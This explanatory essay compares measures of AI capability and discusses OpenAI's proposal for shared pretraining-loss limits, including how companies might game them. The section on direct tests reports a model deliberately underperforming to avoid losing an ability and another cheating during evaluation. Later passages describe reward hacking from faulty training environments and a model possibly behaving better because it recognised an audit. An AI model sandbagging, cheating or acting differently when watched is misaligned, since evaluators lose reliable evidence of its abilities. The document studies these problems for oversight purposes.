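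The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, partly because the held-out set is small. Random error from a small set would scatter the points around a trend and wouldn't make several models in a row improve. A leak could cause that pattern if some of the held-out code had got into the training data of every recent model.

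The change of tokenizer with GPT-4o can't have caused a break in 2026, but it could have made the earlier years look flatter than they were. Suppose the new tokenizer splits OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens and the chart doesn't correct for this. A model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would then have a loss of 0.958 per token instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be an improvement of 0.054 rather than 0.006, and the break in 2026 would be less dramatic.

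Another change of tokenizer could have produced the recent fall only if it had the opposite effect to the earlier one. To lower the loss from GPT-4.5's 0.876 to 0.761 without better prediction, the new tokenizer would have to split the same code into 15% more tokens. Developers rarely want that, because every extra token takes computing power. Publishing the losses in bits per byte would remove most of the doubt.

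### Matching losses to abilities

Pachocki goes beyond the trend and connects particular losses with particular abilities. He associates a loss of about 0.76 with solutions to long-open mathematical problems and expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, says that for AI research Pachocki has in mind a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI itself contributing.

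Yudkowsky replied that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast is a partial counterexample, because it predicted an ability before the model existed, but smaller models already had that ability to some degree. Yudkowsky is right about the abilities on Pachocki's list, such as solving open problems in mathematics. Every earlier model would have scored zero on those problems, and the two-step forecasts described earlier can't find a threshold when every score is zero.

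Pachocki's list also has a large gap between GPT-4, which he associates with useful chains of thought at a loss of about 0.91, and the next entry, which is below 0.8. Models that reason at length appeared in that gap, at 0.904, and brought one of the biggest advances of the period. A forecaster who had the complete and correct list in 2023 would still have missed them.

Matching OpenAI's loss to a list of achievements afterwards gives only weak evidence. The loss has mostly fallen over time, but so have the price of a given ability and the number of unsolved benchmarks, and either could be matched to the same list. The mathematical results are stronger evidence because they began soon after OpenAI switched to a new model. But the new model differed in more than its loss. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra's abilities to reinforcement learning as well as to pretraining, so we can't tell from the switch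 which of them mattered.

OpenAI could test for a loss threshold by taking base models with losses of, say, 0.84, 0.80 and 0.76, giving each the same reinforcement learning, and setting them the same unsolved problems. If only the model with the lowest loss solved any, that would be good evidence for a threshold. OpenAI would then have to repeat the test with more reinforcement learning, because a threshold that moved with the amount of later training would not depend on loss alone.

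Pachocki made the prediction for 0.68 to 0.70 in advance, which counts in its favor. But "transformative capabilities" is so broad that almost any notable result in 2027 would count as a success, and AI was advancing quickly enough to make some notable result likely whatever the loss. A real forecast would name specific tests and give a probability that a model in that range will pass each one.

Forecasters also can't say when OpenAI will reach that range. Its internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. The loss would reach 0.70 in about February 2027 if it fell by 0.156 a year, but not until spring 2028 at the earlier rate of 0.022 a year.

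## How do other measures of capability compare?

Regulators and developers use several other measures to decide when a model needs closer scrutiny. Useful points of comparison are whether a measure detects important changes, whether it saturates (stops separating models because they all score near the top), whether it reflects post-training, how early it is available, whether it allows comparisons between developers, and how much it costs. Loss is cheap to measure and available early, but it doesn't reflect post-training, and OpenAI and Anthropic measure it on different private texts.

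### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. For pretraining, a common approximation is:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so the earlier example with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10^23 operations to train. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26, as did US President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which his successor revoked.

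Compute suits lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. The calculation takes little effort, and the unit is the same for every company. Large training runs are also hard to hide because they need so many chips. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 29,000 chips for 100 days.

The weakness of training compute as a measure is that developers need less of it each year to reach the same capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, compared models' benchmark results with their training compute and estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, an ability that needs 10^26 operations now will need 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 4.6 × 10^23 in three years. Patel and Han's experiments imply a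 slower rate of about 1.9 times a year, but they used small models and public methods. At either rate, the models that fall below a fixed legal compute threshold can be more capable every year.

Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that people often overestimate the compute behind its models, 机器之心 reports. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

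So a compute threshold of 10^26 may still catch Anthropic's largest models but misses others that were at the frontier when they came out. backslashN also sees a problem for international agreements. One proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every computing cluster big enough to exploit them. If frontier models need far less compute than people thought, inspectors would have many more clusters to monitor.

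### Effective compute

Effective compute tries to repair this by giving credit for better methods. It is the amount of compute that an older, reference method would have needed to match the new model. If L_ref(C) is the loss that the reference method reaches with compute C, a model with loss L has the effective compute C_eff that solves:

L_ref(C_eff) = L

In their safety frameworks, several companies have used increases in effective compute to decide when to repeat their tests for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for new evaluations after every fourfold increase. OpenAI's framework of the same year used a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework used a sixfold one.

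Under the scaling law fitted earlier, doubling both the parameters and the training text of the 70-billion-parameter model quadruples its compute and lowers its loss by 0.046 nats. A new method that lowered loss by the same amount with no extra compute would also count as a fourfold increase. This makes the trigger sensitive to small errors. If the measured fall were off by up to 0.01 nats, the estimate could be anywhere from about 2.9-fold to 5.6-fold. In Yano and colleagues' experiments, changing the learning rate alone moved loss by more than 0.01 nats, with little effect on ability.

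A developer can use a benchmark trend instead of a loss trend, and the choice greatly affects when a trigger is reached. If better methods give a sixfold gain each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, they alone would set off a fourfold trigger after about nine months. At the rate implied by Patel and Han, that would take over two years. A trigger based on loss would also have missed almost everything that separated o3 from GPT-4o. Anthropic's 2024 policy partly dealt with this by also requiring tests once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated, and Google DeepMind had a similar rule for every three months. These rules set deadlines instead of measuring progress, so they can't miss a change because someone chose the wrong measure.

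### Likelihood of correct answers

Another option is to keep log loss but measure it on the answers to test questions. For a question q with a reference answer a, the loss is:

answer loss = −ln p(a | q) / length of a

Unlike general loss, answer loss is calculated only from the tokens that answer the question. It also measures progress before a model gets anything right. If three small models assign probabilities of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01 to the correct answer, and each assigns a higher probability to a wrong one, all three score zero for accuracy, but the first has the highest answer loss and the third has the lowest.

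Two projects from 2025 tested how much this helps when developers use small models to choose training data. *DataDecide*, by Magnusson and colleagues, trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on 25 collections of text and tested whether results from the small models could predict which collection in each pair was better for the largest size. Ranking the collections by the performance of models of a single small size (150 million parameters) got about 80% of the pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing. With measures based on answer likelihood, the predictions were more than 80% correct on benchmarks including MMLU, HellaSwag and the programming test HumanEval, using 0.01% of the largest models' compute. The programming result is the most useful, because models that small can hardly write a working program, so their accuracy is almost no help in comparing collections.

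*Signal and Noise*, by Heineman and colleagues, defines a benchmark's signal as how far apart it puts different models, and its noise as how much one model's score varies between neighbouring snapshots late in training. Switching from accuracy to loss on the correct answer raised the ratio of signal to noise from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on the programming benchmark MBPP.

Both projects were about choosing between base models, where answer loss works best. A post-trained model may give a correct answer in different words or after a page of reasoning, and the probability of the reference answer is then a poor measure of its ability. Answer loss also ignores the wrong options, which caused the trouble with multiple-choice tests described earlier. And it can't detect an ability that nobody thought to write questions for.

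### The Epoch Capabilities Index

ECI deals with saturation by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. It borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates the ability of the people taking a test and the difficulty of its questions together. Each model has a capability θ, and each benchmark has a difficulty b and a slope a. In its simplest form the model is:

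expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Here are two invented benchmarks and two invented models.

| | Benchmark A (b = 130, a = 0.15) | Benchmark B (b = 150, a = 0.10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model X, capability 140 | 82% | 27% |
| Model Y, capability 146 | 92% (predicted) | 40% |

Nobody ran Model Y on Benchmark A, but its 40% on Benchmark B is enough to put its capability at about 146, and we can then use the formula to estimate the missing score. In practice the capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown, and Ho and colleagues estimated them together from about 200 models and 40 benchmarks. Their method needed no new tests, and it covers finished models with all their post-training. The index keeps working as long as someone keeps adding harder benchmarks.

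Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. The effect of one point on a given test varies with the model's score on that test. On Benchmark B, it adds 2.5 percentage points for a model that scores 50%, but only about half a percentage point for one that scores 95%.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI capability has a proper unit. One degree Celsius is always the same amount of "hotter", but one point on an AI capability index need not always be the same amount of "better". Choosing where to put 130 and 150 is harmless, like choosing Celsius over Fahrenheit, but we could also stretch the scale unevenly. For example, if three models score 130, 140 and 150, replacing each score θ with 2^((θ − 130)/10) gives them scores of 1, 2 and 4. If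 we also adjust the formula that predicts benchmark results from these scores, its predictions stay exactly the same, so benchmark results can't show which scale is right. But progress from one model to the next is steady on the first scale and accelerating on the second.

Saying that capabilities are progressing "twice as fast" requires a scale with a fixed unit, and such claims now matter in practice. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes one threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 policy as being met when capabilities progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. It argues that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that progress since October 2025 has been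 about twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times.

Lewis's objection applies less to a sudden break, though. If the pace of progress doubles on a particular day, it still doubles that day on any smoothly bent version of the scale. But bending the scale can change the apparent size of a gradual speed-up, and it can change comparisons between averages over long periods. ECI can therefore give useful evidence of an abrupt change, but claims about slow acceleration depend much more on the choice of scale.

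ECI has other limits because it combines benchmark scores into one number. Developers can tune models for well-known benchmarks, and a single number can't show that a model is strong at programming but weak at biology. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found on ECI and two similar measures comes mostly from programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, so it may not extend to other work.

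### Time horizon

Hours look like a more natural unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR measures it like this:

1. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an estimate if there are none.
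2. The model attempts each task several times, with software that gives it tools.
3. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures.

The curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks h and β to minimise the curve's log loss on the results, giving less weight to tasks that have many near-duplicates. For Claude Opus 4.6, h is about 12 hours and β works out at about 0.6, which gives an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task and 30% on a 48-hour task. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a little over an hour here.

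Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file as of October 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours | 70 minutes |

Time horizon captures improvements that loss doesn't. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a horizon of 5 minutes for GPT-4o and 119 minutes for o3 on the same tasks and software, although their base models have almost the same loss. But a horizon takes longer to measure than a loss. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation typically takes one to two weeks, partly because people have to check whether the model cheated.

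The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because too few of the tasks are hard enough to test it. Understanding AI reports that METR's staff have urged people not to treat the latest results as exact. Of the 228 tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of those. No task was longer than 30 hours. METR labelled any horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

METR (2026) tested how much the result for Opus 4.6 depends on choices like these. Without the publicly available tasks, its 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to about 7, mainly because it did very well on a handful of public tasks about optimising machine-learning code. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. The horizon also fell, from 12 hours to 9, when METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, even though this made its record better than it really was.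 A few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length.

Trends in time horizons are more robust than individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while systematic errors in the human completion times could raise or lower a horizon by a factor of 2.3. But even if the doubling time is reliable, doublings don't all represent the same gain in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI, and found hardly any increase in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

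In November 2026, METR published new measurements with longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. METR also added tasks that need judgement, and models did much worse on them. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*).

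A horizon therefore applies only to tasks like the ones METR used. METR (2026) puts horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than those for software. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published for real work inside the companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam concludes that the charts are badly misleading. Much of the gap probably comes from comparing neat, self-contained tasks with messy ones, which METR had warned against, and from converting ECI into hours. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to read "one week" as a week of an employee's ordinary work.

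### Forecasting how agents will score

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared some of these measures as forecasting tools. Each method started from either a model's training compute or its release date. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from that input with an S-shaped curve. Others first predicted a general measure of ability with a straight line, then converted it into a benchmark score. The general measure was either the model's Elo rating, which is based on people's votes between pairs of answers, or PC-1, a weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as one number can.

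Pimpale and colleagues backtested these six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They fitted each method to older models and used it to predict the scores of the best newer ones. These are the typical errors in percentage points.

| Method | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight to the benchmark | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

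Release date gave better predictions than compute in both of the two-step methods, even though Pimpale and colleagues had adjusted compute for models that developers deliberately trained on extra text. For those models, they used the smallest amount of compute that would have reached the same loss. Release date probably did better because it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger training runs. But release date only works for the best models of their day. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all models, the error was 14.6 points using release date, 10.2 using compute and 6.8 using PC-1.

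They then forecast three agent benchmarks using release date and Elo. They predicted that in January 2026, agents with well-optimised software would score 87% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and agents with a simple set-up would score 54%. According to Aaron Staley, commenting in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), the best score was about 75% in August 2025. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. The 87% forecast was several points too high, which is within the method's usual error.

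The forecast for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, was probably too cautious. Pimpale and colleagues predicted a score of 0.73 for January 2026 and expected agents to match the expert baseline of 1 around December of that year, with an interval from 2025 to 2033. METR's time-horizon suite includes five RE-Bench tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in at most half of its attempts at four of them, but Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 86% to 100%. METR converts the scores into passes and failures, so its results aren't in the same units as the forecast, but agents seem to have improved faster than expected. Pimpale and colleagues had warned of this possibility because nearly all their data predated reasoning models.

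### Direct tests of dangerous capabilities

Of these measures, only answer loss on the right questions would have distinguished O'Brien and colleagues' ordinary models from the ones they trained without dual-use biology. Direct tests of biological knowledge did distinguish them, and direct tests can also measure practical help. The Frontier Model Forum describes a trial in which beginners carry out a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model and some without, and the evaluators compare the two groups' success rates.

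Such trials are expensive because people work slowly and their results vary a lot. If 10% of beginners succeed alone and 25% succeed with a model, a trial with 30 people in each group estimates the difference with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so it could easily miss the 15-point difference. With 100 people in each group, the standard error is about 5 points. By the time the trial ends, the developer may have a newer model.

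A model can also score below its true capability on a test because evaluators haven't drawn out its best performance, which researchers call under-elicitation. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-Bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with their simple agent software, while the best public software got 62.2% from the same model. A company with a safety threshold at 50% would have reached opposite conclusions from the two results. Their forecasts for simple and optimised agents on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, differed by only 11 points, but they attribute this to how little effort had gone into optimising agents for it, so a small gap may not mean that elicitation matters little. Loss has an advantage here because measuring it takes no skill at elicitation.

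The other distortion comes from models that can tell they are being tested. A model might do badly on purpose if a high score would lead to restrictions, or behave more carefully than it would in ordinary use. In a 2024 experiment by Apollo Research, Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately gave wrong answers to arithmetic questions after reading that its developers would remove its arithmetic ability if it scored high. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning during its evaluation of the model and concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely (*Progress Report*, 2025). The same review found many cases of cheating, which raises scores. This check works only while evaluators can read the model's reasoning.

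Some dangers have no good direct test. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Some of the evidence came from a survey about use of the model, which METR considered weak because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

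### The measures side by side

The entry for effective compute depends on whether the developer calculates it from loss or from benchmarks.

| Measure | Important changes it notices | Saturates? | Includes post-training? | When available | Comparable across developers? | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out loss | Broad gains in prediction, rarely a single skill | No, but its floor is unknown | No | During pretraining | Only on the same text | Very low |
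| Training compute | Bigger training runs, not better ones | No | Counts the operations, not their effect | Before training | Yes, if disclosed | Almost none |
| Effective compute | Bigger runs and better methods | Only if based on benchmarks | Only if based on benchmarks | During or after training | Only with a shared reference | Low |
| Likelihood of correct answers | Gains on the subjects tested, even early ones | Later than accuracy | Poorly | During pretraining | Yes, on shared questions | Low |
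| ECI | Broad gains, mainly in programming and mathematics | Not while harder benchmarks keep coming | Yes | Once the finished model has benchmark scores | Yes | Low, using existing scores |
| Time horizon | Gains on long software tasks | Yes, near the longest tasks | Yes | A week or more after testers get the model | Yes | High |
| Direct tests | Gains in the danger tested | Often | Yes, if evaluators elicit it well | Usually late | Rarely, because tests differ | Highest |

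## Could laboratories use loss as a shared limit?

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed that AI developers agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would commit not to cross the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Further limits would work the same way.

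*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the key passage at length. The passage leaves most of the details open. Pachocki expects transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't propose a number for the first limit or name the other measurements. Three OpenAI employees soon told critics that the company wasn't making a specific proposal.

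Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman took up the idea in an essay on 30 November. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), they called for shared safety standards between companies and said that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. They named no outside verifier in the essay.

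According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026), Pachocki wants an agreement because a company that slows down alone risks handing control of the technology to one that doesn't. Anthropic also wants one. 机器之心 reports that on the day Altman and Brockman published their essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree mainly about what to measure.

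### Why loss?

机器之心 gives four reasons for Pachocki's choice. Loss sums up a broad range of abilities in one number, and it doesn't saturate as quickly as ordinary benchmarks. It might be an early sign of abilities that nobody has tested. Developers can also measure it before they begin reinforcement learning, which may carry risks of its own.

An advantage of a loss limit is that developers can apply it before they finish a model. Loss falls gradually during pretraining, and developers can use a scaling law to predict roughly a run's final loss, so they can plan a run that stays above the limit or stop one that is about to cross it. A developer that relied on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would learn that a model was over the limit only after finishing it. By then someone could steal the model, or the company's own researchers could start using it.

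The argument that loss gives early warning is weaker, since nobody has reliably predicted which abilities will appear at which loss. But developers could still agree to stop at a loss of 0.70 without knowing what a model at 0.69 could do, as long as they thought unexpected abilities were likely enough.

Loss also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. For this reason, Tenobrus, a METR employee whose personal comments Mowshowitz quotes, considered perplexity much better than compute alone, though he wasn't sure it was the right measure. Kaplan agrees that loss reflects ability far better than training compute does.

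The proposal also fits what loss measures best. Monitors that read the chain of thought become less useful as loss falls, and Pachocki's example of a milestone is developing a replacement for them. Developers would therefore stop when this method of oversight was weakening and resume when they had a better one.

### Comparing 0.76 with 0.24

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra base model has a loss of 0.761, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 base model has a loss of 0.237. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so the lower figure doesn't show that Anthropic's model is better at predicting text.

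Tokenizers add to the problem. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two companies have equally good models, each with a total loss of 190 nats on the same 1,000 bytes of code. If one tokenizer produces 250 tokens and the other 325, the losses are 0.76 and 0.58 nats per token. A minimum allowed loss of 0.70 nats per token would stop the second company but not the first.

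Tokenizers can't plausibly explain the whole gap, because Anthropic's would have to produce 3.2 times as many tokens as OpenAI's. Some of the gap may come from the text, since a codebase full of standard configuration files is easier to predict than one full of unusual algorithms. The units may also differ. According to Faisal, Kaplan warned that each company uses its own. If we guess that OpenAI's tokens average 3.5 bytes of code, a loss of 0.761 nats per token equals 0.22 nats per byte. That is close to Anthropic's figure, so outsiders can't tell from the two numbers which company is ahead.

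The OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for tokenizers isn't hard. Davidmanheim accepted that the proposal's wording allows this adjustment, but objected that other companies shouldn't have to explain why a rule needs changing to be fair.

As a stopgap, each company could measure progress against its own earlier models. Mowshowitz considers this good enough at first, because how loss changes within one family of models matters most. A limit might then forbid a company from going more than 5% below its best loss of November 2026. The lowest loss allowed would be 0.695 for OpenAI's internal model, down from 0.732, and 0.214 for Anthropic's, down from 0.225.

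But equal percentages needn't mean equal progress, because nobody knows how much of each loss is unavoidable. If the unavoidable loss were 0.50 on OpenAI's code and 0.10 on Anthropic's (both figures are invented), a 5% fall would remove 16% of the avoidable loss at OpenAI but only 9% at Anthropic. A relative limit would also keep the companies in their current order, which those behind might not accept.

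### What a common test would need

A fairer approach is to score every company's models on the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a reasonable third party could make a shared dataset fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, AI Futures Project). Collecting the text would probably be easy, but the evaluator would have to settle several other details before the scores could support a limit.

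The text must be new to every model. Each new generation of models would therefore need newer text, which might be easier or harder to predict. An evaluator could adjust for this by keeping an old open-weight model as a reference. If the reference model scored 0.60 bits per byte on last year's text and 0.63 on this year's, the evaluator could raise the limit by 0.03. The adjustment is approximate, because a stronger model's loss might change by a different amount.

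The kind of text used to measure loss may matter less than it seems. In Ivanov's regression, it made hardly any difference whether the loss was measured on web text, code or miscellaneous material. However, the regression covered open-weight models whose developers had no reason to manipulate their loss. A limit also needs more precision than a comparison across 19 very different models. At OpenAI's recent pace, an error of 0.01 nats corresponds to just over three weeks of progress.

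Per-token losses from models with different tokenizers must be converted to a common scale before they can be compared. *The weighted perplexity benchmark* first recovers each model's total loss by multiplying its number of tokens by the logarithm of its perplexity. In the example above, both totals are 190 nats, so dividing them by the first tokenizer's 250 tokens gives both models a loss of 0.76 nats per token. Bits per byte also provides a common scale, apart from the possible bias from vocabulary size described earlier.

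The evaluator also has to set how much earlier text a model sees before each prediction. *Rethinking Perplexity* (2026) finds that input length biases the measured perplexity. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 nats on the first 100 tokens of any input, where it has little earlier text to use, and 0.7 on the rest. On a file of 10,000 tokens, its average loss is 0.71 if it reads the file whole but 0.83 if it reads the file as ten separate pieces. That difference is as large as the fall in OpenAI's loss from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

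Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* describes how to give the model more context when a text is too long to process at once. The evaluator slides a window along the text one token at a time, but this requires a separate calculation for every token. Moving the window in larger steps takes less computation and still gives most predictions plenty of context.

A company normally benefits if test material leaks into its training data, because its scores improve. Under a loss limit, a leak would lower its model's loss and bring the company to the stopping point sooner, so it would have little reason to cheat this way. It might instead claim that a leak had pushed the loss below the limit. The evaluator could check for contamination by scoring the model on similar text written in the previous week.

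Finally, someone outside the company should do the scoring. Scoring requires the base model's probability for every token, which companies rarely give to outsiders. An evaluator could run the model on the company's own computers, or the company could run it on sealed text and hand over the results. In the second case, the evaluator would need a way to confirm that the company had used the right model and hadn't altered its probabilities. Larsen and colleagues point out that Pachocki named no one in the post to judge compliance, and they support the idea only if a reasonable third party does so.

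### Making a model look worse

Companies could still change their models to suit a shared test. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to aim for a particular value. Companies usually want their models to look capable, but a company near a limit would want its base model to look weaker than it is.

Kaplan argues that a company could let its model's pretraining loss get worse with almost no harm to its business, because customers don't buy pretraining loss and employees don't use it to do their work. To understate the model's ECI score, however, the company would have to make the product worse, which would hurt sales, or report a false result, which auditors would have a better chance of catching.

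Ivanov's imagined model that never writes the letter Z is an extreme example. It has infinite perplexity but can still write "Let the unknown be y" or choose another word. Anyone who checked which tokens caused the loss would notice the trick at once, but Larsen and colleagues suspect that subtler versions exist.

A company can change its model's loss through ordinary training choices, without intending to deceive anyone. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include how a developer lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining and whether it trains for something besides predicting the next token. Yano and colleagues found that a constant learning rate can clearly raise the loss without making the fine-tuned model worse, though the effect might be smaller in a frontier model. If two recipes produce equally good products, a company under a loss limit has a reason to choose the one with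 the higher loss.

This makes it hard to say what counts as manipulation. Larsen and colleagues ask what an auditor should conclude if a company starts training its models to predict several tokens at once or adopts a strange tokenizer, since either change might be good engineering.

They suggest that technically skilled auditors read the company's training code and examine its data. The auditors could also bring out hidden ability by briefly training the model further on ordinary next-token prediction. If the loss fell sharply, the model was more capable than its original loss suggested. This test would probably detect a change to the learning rate at the end of a run. It might fail if the company had used training data whose effect on loss was hard to undo.

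According to Newsroom America, Pachocki's defence is that ordinary benchmarks are open to interpretation and companies can game them too. Davidmanheim likewise thinks perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, unless a company deliberately sabotages its score on a known dataset. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a company could easily raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about.

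Stein-Perlman's argument is stronger when loss is used as a limit. A very low loss on fresh text is hard to get without a good model, so a company can't easily fake one to look capable, but it can easily get a high loss to stay under a limit.

Kaplan slightly overstates the contrast with ECI, though. A company could understate a model's score, without making the product worse or lying outright, by testing it with the kind of simple agent software that roughly halved a programming score in Pimpale and colleagues' work. Outsiders can repeat such a test once a model is on sale, but an internal model might speed up AI research for months before outsiders can test it.

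The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan suggested regulatory scrutiny might deter manipulation. Larsen and colleagues are also fairly relaxed about the most blatant manipulation, because they expect people to notice it and hope that companies would then improve the standard.

### More reinforcement learning

An honest company could comply with a limit and still defeat its purpose by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which is how o3 overtook GPT-4.5 despite having a higher loss. Kaplan expects a cap on pretraining to push companies towards smaller, cheaper base models with very intensive reinforcement learning. Companies might also move some next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where base-model loss wouldn't include it.

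Companies have already turned to reinforcement learning without a cap on pretraining. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how they did so after progress in scaling up pretraining had slowed. A cap might not have slowed progress much then, since the loss of OpenAI's models was hardly falling anyway.

Larsen and colleagues think that today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build smarter systems despite the cap. They would therefore add other limits, which Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" allows for, but still adopt this one. A weak standard could make people less willing to agree on a stronger one, but they think it's more likely to provide a basis for one.

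Kaplan also warns that the shift could make models more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model earns rewards. If one rewards the wrong thing, intensive training can strengthen bad behaviour or teach the model to pursue a high score by any means. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has linked some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments. According to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, the company paused its highest-risk reinforcement-learning work.

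Better base models may also learn good behaviour more easily. Kaplan compared four Claude models that entered post-training in the same batch. An automated audit scored each model for misaligned behaviour (lower is better). The table lists them from the weakest base model to the strongest.

| Model | Misaligned behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
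| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested. It may have behaved better because it recognised the audit.

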